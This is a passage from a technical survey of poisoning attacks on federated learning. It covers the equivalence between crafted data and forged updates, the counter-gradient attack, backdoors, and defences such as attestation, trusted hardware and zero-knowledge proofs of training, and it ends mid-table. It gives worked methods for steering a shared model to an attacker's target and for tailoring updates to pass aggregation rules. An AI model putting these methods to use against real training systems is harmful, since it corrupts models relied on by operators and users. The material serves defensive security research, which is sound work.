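The rejection of data poisoners with white-box access is the weakest of the six, though it has some support in the case of phones. If the server selects 1,000 of ten million phones in each round, an attacker must control about 6,900 phones for an even chance of receiving the current model in a given round. Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for model poisoning is 1,000 phones, enough to receive the model in only about one round in ten.

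In cross-silo training, however, most institutions receive the model in every round. A hospital analyst might be able to open the model file and edit patient records without permission to change the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not consider this attacker. Their argument against white-box data poisoners concerns phones, and the only data poisoners they consider in institutions are customers and patients.

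Avent and colleagues assume the opposite. They say that attackers in federated learning can generally inspect the model's parameters, because the server sends the model to all participants. They also describe a malicious user who keeps changing the training data as training progresses.

An attacker may have more access to some phones than to others. Someone operating thousands of unmodified phones could get the model from one hijacked phone, then choose the other phones' data to suit it. Shejwalkar and colleagues let compromised clients share data and updates with each other, but they do not consider this mix of hijacked and unmodified phones. The server would rarely select the hijacked phone in a very large population, so the attacker's copy of the model would usually be out of date, though it could be fairly recent in a small population.

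It is therefore reasonable to predict that a keyboard with a billion users won't face a white-box data poisoner, but the same prediction is poorly supported for hospitals and small apps. Bouaziz and colleagues, who build their experiments around this attacker, agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that attackers can forge gradients in far fewer systems than they can poison data. The two groups disagree about how much harm poisoned data can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed data optimised for maximum damage as slow to produce and ineffective, citing a method that took about ten days to prepare poison for part of a handwritten-digit dataset.

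## The case that crafted data can match a forged update

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that in one kind of federated learning, forging updates gives an attacker no more power than poisoning data, contrary to the assumption in both cases so far. If attackers can steer training to a final model by forging a client's messages, they can also steer it as close to that model as they like by choosing the client's data.

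Shejwalkar and colleagues object that forged updates are unrealistic. Farhadkhani and colleagues reply that this matters little if a fake account with crafted data can do the same harm, and they note that Facebook removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. A data poisoner can also hand over the whole dataset and prove that the client computed everything correctly. In content moderation, where people often disagree about the right answer, the poisoner can also claim that the data are sincere.

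### Personal models tied to a global one

In this setting each client keeps a personal model and also contributes to a global one, much as a phone keyboard might adapt to its owner while learning from everyone. With θ again the global model, write φₙ for client n's personal model and Dₙ for its data. With N clients, training looks for the models that minimise

L₁(φ₁, D₁) + … + L_N(φ_N, D_N) + c‖θ − φ₁‖² + … + c‖θ − φ_N‖².

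Each L measures how badly a personal model fits its owner's data. The remaining terms, called the regularisation, penalise personal models that lie far from the global one, and the constant c sets how strong the penalty is. As c grows, the personal models merge into one and the system becomes ordinary federated learning.

In each round, the server sends θ to the clients. Each client adjusts its personal model φₙ to balance fit against penalty, then returns the gradient of its penalty with respect to θ, which is 2c(θ − φₙ). This gradient is the client's update, φₙ − θ, multiplied by −2c, so a client that can forge one can forge the other. The server sums the gradients, multiplies the sum by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from θ.

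The theorem has two main assumptions. First, every client's loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that any point where the gradient is zero is a lowest point. Second, a client that supplies enough data must recover the model that labeled the data. More precisely, if a client's inputs are drawn at random and labeled by a model φ, then with enough of them the client's personal model must end up within any chosen distance of φ, with any chosen probability below 1, whatever data the other clients hold. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") and prove that linear and logistic regression have this property. They argue that designers should want it, because otherwise an honest client might contribute more and more data without ever getting a model that suits it.

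Given these assumptions and a constant learning rate, the theorem states that for any target model T the following are equivalent:

- Some sequence of forged gradients settles at a fixed value and brings the global model to T.
- For every distance ε above zero, some dataset on the attacker's client puts the final global model within ε of T.

The theorem does not cover a sequence of vectors that never converges, such as one that keeps growing to make training diverge. It also compares only the final models. Model replacement can install an attacker's model in a single round, whereas the poisoned client here takes part in every round until training converges.

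### From a forged gradient to a dataset

An attacker who can forge updates can always send what a data poisoner would send, so only the converse, that crafted data can match a forged update, needs a proof. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove it using an intermediate attack, in which the attacker forges the client's personal model, holds it fixed and computes the messages from it honestly. They call this a model attack, but it is narrower than model poisoning.

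Suppose the forged gradients settle at g while the global model settles at T. The global model has stopped moving, so the honest clients' gradients must add up to −g. The attacker now needs a personal model φ whose honest message at T is g:

2c(T − φ) = g, so φ = T − g/(2c).

With this personal model, the gradients at T sum to zero. Because the losses are convex, T minimizes their sum, and honest training ends there.

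The attacker next replaces the forged personal model with data by drawing random inputs, labelling them with φ and letting the unmodified code train on them. By the recovery assumption, enough of these examples bring the personal model as close to φ as the attacker wants. The proof must also show that a small error in the personal model causes only a small error in the global model. The minimum is unique, so moving the global model more than ε away from T raises the loss by at least some fixed amount. If the personal model is close enough to φ, the penalty changes too little to offset that increase, and the minimum stays within ε of T. The recovery assumption guarantees success only with high probability, but that is enough to prove that a suitable dataset exists.

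### An example with a single number

Suppose the model is a single number that serves as the prediction for every label, and c is 1. The penalties are smallest when the global number is the mean of the personal ones. Nine honest clients have so much data labelled 0 that their personal numbers stay at 0. An attacker who controls the tenth client wants a global number of 1. For the mean to be 1, the ten personal numbers must add up to 10, so the attacker's must be 10.

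The gradients give the same answer. At a global number of 1, each honest client sends a gradient of 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, for a total of 18. The attacker must send −18 to cancel this, so the formula gives φ = 1 + 18/2 = 10.

To do this with data, the attacker stores examples labelled 10. If the loss on each example is half the squared error, m examples give a personal number of 10m/(m + 1.8), and the global number is a tenth of that.

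| Examples labelled 10 | Attacker's personal number | Global number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.357 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.847 |
| 100 | 9.82 | 0.982 |
| 1,000 | 9.98 | 0.998 |

The attack fails if the system accepts only labels between −1 and 1. No amount of such data can raise the attacker's personal number above 1, so the global number cannot exceed 0.1. A forged gradient of −18 still holds the global number at 1. No permitted data can represent the number 10, so the recovery assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

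The attacker also had to know the honest clients' numbers. If they were 0.5, the same dataset would move the global number to 1.45. An attacker who forges gradients can see the error and correct it in the next round, but one who had to choose the data before training cannot.

### The counter-gradient attack

The formula for φ requires g, so Farhadkhani and colleagues first need a forged-gradient attack that settles. Theirs, the counter-gradient attack, starts from an estimate ĝ of the sum of the honest gradients, obtained much as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues had suggested. The attacker then sends

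(θ − T)/η − ĝ,

which would move the global model exactly to T if the honest clients repeated their last gradients. The real result misses T by η times the change in the honest sum since the previous round, and that change shrinks as training settles. With the squared penalty, smooth convex losses and a small enough learning rate, the global model provably converges to T.

In the single-number example with a learning rate of 0.01, the global number jumps from 0 to 1 in one round and then goes to 0.82, 1.03, 0.96 and 1.01, while the attacker's gradient settles at −18.

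The attacker needs only the learning rate, the last two global models and the target. Anyone who controls the training code has access to all of these. An attacker who can only poison data cannot run the counter-gradient attack to find g, and would have to estimate g another way, perhaps by simulating the training on similar data. The theorem proves that the right dataset exists, but not that a no-box data poisoner could find it.

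### The test on handwritten digits

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each. The attacker's target model classified each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, so its accuracy was zero. Under the squared penalty, the counter-gradient attack reduced the distance between the global model and this target to zero.

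They then reproduced the attack with crafted data. Labelling random images with the forged personal model would work in principle but might take a great many images, so they adjusted each image so that the forged model gave all ten digits almost equal probability. Images near the boundaries between labels are the most informative about where those boundaries lie. With 2,000 of these images against 60,000 honest ones, the attacker made the global model relabel the digits as planned.

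Several details in the appendix make this less practical than it sounds. The crafted images could contain pixel values that no real image has. Each image had ten probabilities instead of a single label, and an attacker limited to ordinary labels would need at least ten copies of each image, or 20,000 in all, to express them. Convergence was slow, so the researchers started training close to the poisoned model they expected. The experiment therefore shows that training would stay at the poisoned model once it got there, but gives little evidence of how many rounds that would take. When the researchers forced the pixel values into the valid range, the attacker needed about 100,000 images against only two honest clients.

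### When one example is enough

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in linear regression with the squared penalty, for any honest data and any target, there is a single example that moves the final global model exactly to the target. In the single-number case, an example labelled 28 achieves this. When the personal number is 10, the example pulls it upwards with a strength of 28 − 10 and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 2 × (10 − 1). Both equal 18, so the personal number stays at 10.

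The example has to become more extreme as the number of clients grows. In the paper's construction, the length of its input grows in proportion to that number, and its label grows with the square of it, so basic outlier checks could catch the example in a large system. The attacker can keep the inputs to a normal length by using many examples instead, but the number of examples then grows with the square of the number of clients, and their labels still have to grow. In the single-number case with 100 clients, the one label would have to be 298.

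### A penalty that blocks the attack

Removing the square from the penalty stopped the counter-gradient attack in the MNIST test. With a penalty of c‖θ − φₙ‖, each client pulls on the global model with strength c, no matter how far away its personal model is. In the single-number example, the global number becomes the median of the personal numbers instead of the mean, so if nine clients are at 0, it stays at 0 whatever the tenth does.

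Forging does not get around this limit, because no honest client could send a gradient longer than c, so the server can ignore any that is longer. The theorem also covers the unsquared penalty, so crafted data and forged gradients can still reach the same targets, but both can reach far fewer. Norm bounding had a similar effect in the earlier logistic regression example.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

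Farhadkhani and colleagues use the equivalence to show that known limits on defending against Byzantine attacks also apply to data poisoning. They consider algorithms that guarantee the global model stays close to the average of the honest clients' preferred models, with an error of at most C times the largest disagreement between any two honest clients. If the attacker controls at least half of the clients, no algorithm can guarantee this, whatever the value of C. With F malicious clients out of N, no algorithm can guarantee it for a C below F/(N − F).

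Suppose 80 of 100 clients hold data that express the number 0, the other 20 hold data that express 1, and 20 clients are malicious. If the malicious clients are the 20 at 1, all the honest clients are at 0, and the algorithm has to return 0. If the malicious clients are instead 20 of the 80 at 0, the honest average is 20/80, or 0.25, and an answer of 0 is off by a quarter of the gap between the honest clients' values. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

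In this argument, every client runs honest code on data that an honest client could hold. The argument doesn't assume convexity either, so the limit also applies where the equivalence fails. How much the limit matters depends on the attacker's share of the clients and on heterogeneity, the extent to which honest clients differ. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, consider language data heterogeneous enough to make such limits serious, since honest people would finish a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names. But if the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of clients, the ceiling Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning, the unavoidable error is only about a thousandth of the largest disagreement.

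### How far the equivalence reaches

Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no dataset can single out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore apply their theory only to the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed, a case that Bouaziz and colleagues describe as equivalent to logistic regression. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who include three of the theorem's four authors, conclude that protecting training from poisoned data is as hard as protecting the aggregation of gradients. They base this conclusion on the theorem's setting.

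The theorem also sets no limit on how much data the attacker can use. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how to steer a convex model towards a chosen target with poisoned examples. The remaining distance to the target is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoned examples, so halving the distance takes four times as many examples.

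In classification, the attacker may need an enormous number of examples. Suppose ten clients train a logistic regression with a single feature of length at most 1, and c equals 1. The honest clients' examples all have a feature of 1 and labels decided by coin tosses, and there are enough of them to keep the honest weights near 0. For a global weight of 1, the attacker's personal weight must again be 10, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 18. The attacker would need about 400,000 examples with a feature of 1 to counter this pull, because a model with a weight of 10 already gives their labels a probability close to 1, so each example has little effect. A feature of about 0.13 lowers that probability, and about 650 such examples are enough. With 100 clients the number rises to about 71,000, and with 10,000 clients to more than 700 million, far more than a phone could process in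 a round. If 100 of the 10,000 clients were malicious, each would need only about 71,000.

These numbers follow from a general limit that *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives for logistic regression. No example, however extreme, can push the weight vector further in its current direction with a strength above about 0.28 divided by the vector's length. When a single model trains on everyone's data, an attacker therefore cannot reach some target weights until the share of poisoned examples passes a threshold. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if features and labels are unbounded.

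With personal models, the attacker avoids the threshold because the attacker's own model trains only on poisoned data. If the ten clients in the classification example shared a single weight, the attacker would need about 0.86 poisoned examples for every honest one. With 6,000 examples on each honest client, that is about 46,000 poisoned examples, compared with 650 when the models are personal. Exploiting the equivalence therefore takes much less poisoned data in a personalised system than in ordinary federated learning.

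Restricting the poisoned data weakens the attacker further. When Lu and colleagues added poisoned images equal to 10 per cent of the clean MNIST data, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by 64 percentage points. It fell by 27 points when they clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear models can resist poisoning without any defence if the classes are well separated, each class varies little and the attacker is limited to a small set of permitted points.

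Extra data helps the attacker because each client's loss is the sum of the errors on its examples, so a larger dataset counts for more against the penalty. If every client's loss were an average instead, the attacker in the classification example could not raise the global weight above about 0.2, however many examples it used. Farhadkhani and colleagues prefer the sum because it also benefits honest clients with a lot of data. They tested both on pictures of clothing, with 60 per cent of the labels randomised, one client holding 60,000 images and ten others holding ten each. A linear global model reached 80 per cent accuracy with sums and 55 per cent with averages. An operator who switched to averages to limit poisoning could therefore lose much accuracy when clients hold very different amounts of data.

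Finally, the server in the theorem simply adds up the gradients. In the single-number example, the attacker ends up sending −18 while every honest client sends 2, so trimmed mean or Multi-Krum could easily discard the attacker's message. This is true whether the attacker forged the message or produced it from data, because the two messages end up identical. But an attacker who forges can also aim for a message that the rule only just accepts, and the 2022 theorem does not show that data could reproduce it. Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the comparison to robust aggregation in 2024.

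## Who can take over the training code, and whether systems can prevent it

If a system could make every client run the honest training code, model poisoners could only poison their training data. That would help the defender, at least in theory. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for convex models, robust training can have weaker guarantees on unseen data when clients forge updates than when they poison data. Researchers have proposed three ways to enforce honest training, but only a basic form of one has a documented use on phones.

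### Attackers by the access they need

The table runs roughly from the least access to the most.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Capability | Can the attacker read the current model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who feeds data into an app or sensor | Some inputs, rarely the labels | Data poisoning | No |
| User who types or labels falsely | The data from their own use | Data poisoning | No |
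| Owner who modifies their own device | All software on one client | Model poisoning | When the server selects the device |
| Malware with system privileges | All software on each infected client | Model poisoning | When the server selects an infected device |
| Employee of a member institution who edits records | Part or all of one client's data | Data poisoning | Possibly, in every round |
| Employee who runs a member institution's training software | One client's updates | Model poisoning | In every round |
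| Insider at the app maker | The software on every client | Model poisoning | Yes |

An outsider needs no account or device but has little control. A scammer who texts thousands of phones supplies examples to any fraud filter that trains on those texts, but the recipients label them by choosing whether to report them, whereas a user controls both the message and the label.

Malware without system privileges is harder to classify, because what it controls depends on where the training code runs. According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, which describes Google's production system, each app keeps its training examples in a store, and a separate program called the runtime reads them when the server sends a task. An attacker who can write to the store but cannot alter the runtime can only poison data. The runtime may sit inside the app, in which case an attacker who takes over the app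 also controls the training code. It may instead run in a service that another app hosts, and then the attacker controls only the examples.

An insider at the app maker can ship altered training code in an official release, so the altered code will pass a check that compares a phone's software with the official version.

### What is known about real attackers

The best real-world evidence is about data poisoning. Google has described attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter through user data alone. These attempts show that some attackers try to poison a large learning system without breaking into it, although the filter is not a federated system and the attempts don't show that such attacks succeed.

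There is evidence that attackers could break into devices. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, cite published flaws in the software of small connected devices that can let an attacker run code on them remotely. They add that companies often install many devices of the same type, so a single flaw can expose all of them.

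Forged updates may not be rarer than poisoned data for every kind of device. An attacker might need only one working exploit to forge updates from 10,000 smart meters, but would have to interfere with the electricity supply or appliances in 10,000 homes to falsify what the meters measure. Phones are different because anyone can type false data into one, but breaking into many is expensive.

Neither kind of evidence shows how common the attackers are, so the ceilings that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose are still expert judgement. The researchers also assume that operators already keep out fake devices. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. Their low ceiling for model poisoning therefore depends partly on those checks working.

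Researchers tested their defences, described below, against attacks they staged themselves, so the experiments don't measure how often real attacks occur. None of these studies reports an attack on a deployed federated system. Attacks may still have happened, since an operator can easily miss a small loss of accuracy and has little reason to publicise an attack it catches.

### Checking the software on the device

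Remote attestation lets a server check what software a device is running. The device computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the hardware protects. The server compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) reports that Google's production system used Android's attestation service to help ensure that only genuine devices and apps took part. Google's engineers checked devices and apps rather than users' identities because they wanted phones to take part anonymously. The paper says that attestation gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices.

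This kind of check establishes that the app is genuine, but an attacker may be able to hijack a genuine app while it runs, so the check can't establish that a particular update came from honest training. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends attestation to the training run. Its system, Sentinel, relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the device's ordinary software.

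Each round works as follows:

1. The server sends the global model together with a fresh random number.
2. As the client trains, a recorder in the protected part of the processor logs the order in which the program's instructions branch and return. It also logs how the program uses the data, the learning rate, the gradients and the parameters.
3. The recorder signs the log, the update and the random number together. The client therefore cannot swap in another update afterwards or reuse a report from an earlier round.
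4. The server checks that the program followed its expected path, that nothing changed the settings and that the parameters changed only through the normal training steps. It discards any update whose report fails.

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead of recording on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. Recording lengthened training by 9 to 20 per cent, depending on the model, and increased memory use by less than 1 per cent. In the slowest case, one pass over 256 images took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check each report, or about six seconds for 1,000 reports.

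In simulations with 100 clients, Sentinel reduced the success rate of every backdoor attack to zero. With plain averaging, the same attacks succeeded on 8 to 71 per cent of inputs carrying the trigger. The drop to zero is not very surprising, because the attackers either redirected the program to a malicious training routine or replaced the honest update in memory, and the recorder checks for exactly these changes.

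Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also protects against data poisoning, but this protection begins only when the program loads the dataset, which is read-only from then on. If someone relabelled the images before that, the program still follows its expected path and the report passes. Zhang and colleagues' "data-only" attacks replace the update, so they are model poisoning in the terms used here.

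Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built a similar system, SLAPP, for much weaker hardware. Their test device had a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. Before training starts, protected code takes a fingerprint of the program and checks that nobody has altered the stored data since the last verified step. It then lets the program run without interruption and signs the result. In one set of tests, training took 23 seconds and these protections added about 0.6 seconds. The network had only eight neurons, so these results are weak evidence of how much the protections would slow training on a phone.

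Attestation depends on the hardware that holds the key, and both papers exclude physical attacks on that hardware from their threat models. That is reasonable for malware that arrives over a network, but an owner who wants to cheat has physical access to the device. The server also needs a reference for the correct software, which an insider at the app maker may be able to change. Strict checks can also exclude honest people whose devices are too old to pass or have been modified for harmless reasons.

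In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Google researchers Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) call it "possible but difficult" to verify which code runs on devices. They are discussing privacy, mainly what users and auditors can confirm, so this does not contradict Google's earlier report. They list attestation in both directions between clients and servers as a goal for 2025 and later.

### Running the training in trusted hardware

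A device can run the whole training program inside its trusted execution environment instead of in ordinary memory. Ordinary software on the device, including the operating system, then cannot alter the calculation. The environment signs the update, which proves to the server that the approved code produced it.

The main drawback of training entirely on the protected side of the chip is that it uses more protected memory. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes compared SLAPP with a version that did this. Both took about 3.8 seconds to train on 120 hourly electricity readings and verify the result. But training on the protected side used 32 KB of protected working memory instead of 4.7 KB, and 71 KB of protected program storage instead of 17 KB. It also put more code in the part of the device that must be free of bugs, and that code would have to change for any new application.

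These amounts grow quickly with the size of the model. A network with ten million parameters, at four bytes each, needs 40 MB for the parameters alone. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes describe an earlier system, PPFL, that trains one layer at a time to fit into the protected memory. PPFL is designed to keep the training data confidential.

Another way to save memory is to repeat only part of the training in protected hardware and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that does this to catch clients that skip steps or insert false gradients. If the hardware repeats each step with a probability of one in ten, a client that forges all ten steps of its training escapes detection about 35 per cent of the time, but one that forges a single step escapes 90 per cent of the time. Under plain averaging, the attacker can make that single step as large as it likes.

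Operators can also use trusted hardware in their own data centres. Daly and colleagues describe a system in which phones encrypt what they upload, and only approved, publicly inspectable programs running in protected server hardware can decrypt it. In the system's first form, phones still train locally and upload updates. This design protects users from a dishonest operator but does not stop a client from forging its update.

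Daly and colleagues then propose moving the training itself to protected servers. Phones would upload encrypted examples, and the servers would compute each client's gradients. They want to improve privacy and train larger models, since phones can train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters. The change would also eliminate model poisoning by clients, because clients would no longer send updates that they could forge.

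The proposal departs from the original idea that data never leaves the device, and Daly and colleagues redefine federated learning accordingly. They warn that protected hardware adds overhead, which they do not measure, and that bugs or leaks in the hardware could expose private data.

An attacker who compromises a phone would keep some power under this design, because phones prepare the examples before uploading them. Altered software could upload numbers that no real photograph or sentence would produce. To confine attackers to realistic data, the protected servers would have to check the format and range of every example. They would also have to limit how many examples each client can contribute.

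### Proving that an update follows from the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can enforce honest training without trusting the client's hardware.

The client publishes a commitment to its dataset, a short string that hides the data but prevents the client from changing it later. After training, the client proves that its update equals A(D, θ) − θ, the result of running the training algorithm A on the committed dataset D. The client can therefore produce a valid proof only for a reachable update.

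Such proofs are slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested its method, Kaizen, on an image network with ten million parameters, about as large as the models that phones train in practice. Proving one training step on a batch of 16 images took 22 minutes. A client with 1,000 images takes 63 such steps in one pass, so its proof would take about 23 hours. The proof is 1.36 MB, and the server can check it in about a tenth of a second, however many steps it covers.

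Other methods are faster. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each batch in less than a second for a network of the same size, using a graphics processor. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds for the same system. If *zkDL*'s figure is right, proving the client's 63 steps would take about a minute, but on hardware that a phone does not have. These are research benchmarks for proofs of training in general, and none were measured on federated clients.

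A client that proves it carried out every training step correctly may still be able to bias the model. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a random seed determines them. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that someone who picks the seed can use it to bias the model. In federated learning, the server could prevent this by choosing the seed after the client has committed to its data.

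Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the data. This avoids proving each training step, but it works only for convex models. It also fits federated learning poorly, because an honest client often stops after a few steps, well before it reaches the best model for its own data.

### Checks that still allow forged updates

Several systems use similar cryptography to prove something weaker. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), each client proves that its update is long enough and changes how the model responds to a fixed set of test inputs. This is meant to stop clients from collecting rewards for updates that do almost nothing, but a forged update passes if it moves the model far enough. A proof that an update is below a maximum length, like the range proofs that Sun and colleagues suggested, limits the damage but still lets the attacker choose the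 update's direction.

*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) has clients prove how closely the direction of their update matches a benchmark. This restricts the update's direction but not its length, because multiplying an update by 100 does not change its angle to the benchmark. The client can still send an update that no data would produce, as long as it stays within the permitted angle.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) calls its method a proof of training, but the client proves only that its model reaches a stated accuracy on a public dataset. A model with a backdoor could easily pass this test, since a backdoor is meant to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged.

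Other proofs constrain the server. With those in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), anyone can verify that the server excluded outlying updates and averaged the rest as it promised. Producing and checking the proofs takes minutes at the scale tested. Clients also publish commitments to their updates, so the server can't replace one unnoticed. But a client can make a valid commitment to a forged update, and the paper assumes that up to half the clients may send whatever they like, so the server's filter has to deal with those updates.

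### The data poisoner who remains

None of the three methods can verify that the data is true. A client that relabels every handwritten 1 as a 7 can commit to the false labels, train honestly and produce a valid proof. The same update would also pass attestation and trusted hardware checks, because the approved code computed it.

SLAPP is a partial exception because it also verifies how the device collected the data. The dataset starts out verifiably empty, and only the approved sensor program can add readings to it, so malware cannot rewrite the readings before training. In the electricity example, this also protects the labels, since the model learns to predict the next reading from earlier ones. Someone can still run a heater all night to distort what the meter measures, and SLAPP leaves such physical manipulation to robust aggregation.

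The same approach helps much less when a person supplies the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that a phone might attest that an update came from photos taken with its own camera. That would keep out fabricated image files, but the owner could still photograph a misleading scene or label the photo falsely. For a keyboard, the typed text is the data, and no sensor can confirm that the user meant it.

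The methods also differ in which attackers they stop and whether the client can still read the current model.

| Method | Owner who tampers with the device's hardware | Insider who controls only the client app | Can the client still read the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of software in ordinary memory | May still forge updates | May still forge updates | Often |
| Training in the client's trusted hardware | May still forge updates | May still forge updates if the insider also supplies the protected code | Not necessarily |
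| Training in the operator's trusted hardware | Limited to poisoning data | Limited to poisoning data | No, unless the operator releases it |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Limited to poisoning data | Limited to poisoning data | Yes |

A proof of training does not limit what else the client's software does. An attacker with full control of a phone can read the global model, search for the most damaging dataset, commit to it and prove that the update follows from it. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed this white-box data poisoner on the grounds that anyone who could read the model could also forge updates. That reasoning no longer holds when clients must prove their training, so this is the attacker to plan for.

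The server could weaken this attacker by requiring the commitment before it sends the model. The client would then have to choose its data without seeing that round's model, though it might still have one from an earlier round. If the server also required the same dataset in every round, the attacker could not adapt the data at all. But honest clients could not add new data either, and a phone keyboard gains new data whenever its owner types.

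## How much weaker data poisoning is at lowering accuracy

Forcing clients to train honestly helps an operator only if poisoned data does less damage than forged updates. When the attacker's goal is to lower accuracy, most published experiments find that poisoned data does much less damage. But they usually compare carefully optimised forged updates with simple label flipping, so they are weak evidence of how much damage the best possible poisoned data could do.

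### Equal numbers of clients

Fang and colleagues gave each attacker 20 of 100 clients. The data poisoner reversed the order of the labels on those clients, so every handwritten 0 was labeled 9, every 1 was labeled 8, and so on. The model poisoner designed its updates to get past the server's particular aggregation rule. The table shows the weaker version of this attack, in which the model poisoner knew only the data and local models on its own 20 clients. It gives the error rates of neural networks trained on handwritten digits and on images of tissue from patients with bowel cancer. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across clients.

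| Data and rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Forged updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Tissue, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Tissue, median | 17% | 17% | 57% |

Across all 15 combinations of data, model and rule in the study, flipped labels raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points on average, and forged updates raised it by about 30. The gap varied a great deal. For example, on a small set of breast cancer records under Krum, flipped labels raised the error rate from 3 to 14 per cent, and forged updates raised it to 17 per cent.

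Much of the forger's advantage came from knowing the server's aggregation rule. When Fang and colleagues aimed forged updates at the wrong rule, logistic regression on the digits had error rates between 14 and 20 per cent, compared with 13 to 15 per cent for flipped labels. Forged updates aimed at the right rule had produced error rates of about 70 per cent under Krum and 25 per cent under trimmed mean. A data poisoner could also tailor an attack to the rule, but flipping labels doesn't take the rule into account.

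Fang and colleagues also tested the slow data poisoning method that Shejwalkar and colleagues later dismissed. It repeatedly retrains a model and adjusts the poisoned examples to make the model's error as large as possible. The attacker could see all 6,000 training images and needed ten days of computing to produce 240 poisoned ones. When a single computer trained a logistic regression model on all the data, the poisoned images raised the error rate from 10 to 16 per cent.

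In federated training with plain averaging, the error rate rose to 15 per cent when the attacker spread the poisoned data evenly over the 20 clients, and to 11 per cent when one client held all of it. Forged updates raised it to 54 per cent. Under trimmed mean, evenly spread poisoned data raised the error rate from 12 to 13 per cent, and forged updates raised it to 27 per cent.

This test is weaker evidence against optimised data than it seems. Each of 20 clients got 12 poisoned images, while the average client held 60 images. The poison therefore equalled 4 per cent of the training data, while the forger controlled 20 per cent of the updates. The method also optimised the images for training on a single computer and did not account for the server's rule.

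### Stronger versions of both attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues improved both attacks and tested them on systems with many more clients. Their data poisoner pools the data of all compromised clients and flips the labels, either by a fixed rule or with the stand-in model described earlier. It then adds noisy copies of the examples to lengthen the update.

The best amount of poisoned data depends on the server's aggregation rule. The attacker uses as much as possible against plain averaging, norm bounding and trimmed mean, but Multi-Krum tends to reject updates trained on too much poisoned data. In one dataset, the average honest client held about 24 handwritten characters, and Multi-Krum rejected most poisoned updates trained on even slightly more than that. It accepted most of them only when the poisoned dataset was reduced to about ten characters.

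Their model poisoner uses gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. Each step moves the local model in the direction that raises its error on ordinary data. The attacker then rescales the resulting update to suit the server's rule:

- Under plain averaging, it multiplies the update by an enormous number.
- Under norm bounding, it gives the update exactly the permitted length.
- Under Multi-Krum, it looks for the greatest length at which the rule still selects all the forged updates.
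- Under trimmed mean, it tries a range of lengths and keeps the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average.

In two-class logistic regression, gradient ascent and label flipping push the weights in the same direction for a single example, and their steps differ only by a multiplier. When the model gives the right label a probability of 95 per cent, the multiplier is 0.95 for training on the flipped label and 0.05 for gradient ascent on the true label. Label flipping therefore starts faster, but it slows down as the model learns the false labels, while gradient ascent speeds up. When the probability of the right label has fallen to 5 per cent, the multiplier is 0.05 for label flipping and 0.95 for gradient ascent.

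### Accuracy losses when attackers are rare

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attacks on FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs) and Purchase (shopping records). They assumed that 0.1 per cent of clients poison data or 0.01 per cent forge updates, the highest shares they consider realistic. The paper's introduction gives the following accuracies under plain averaging.

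| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning (0.1%) | Model poisoning (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
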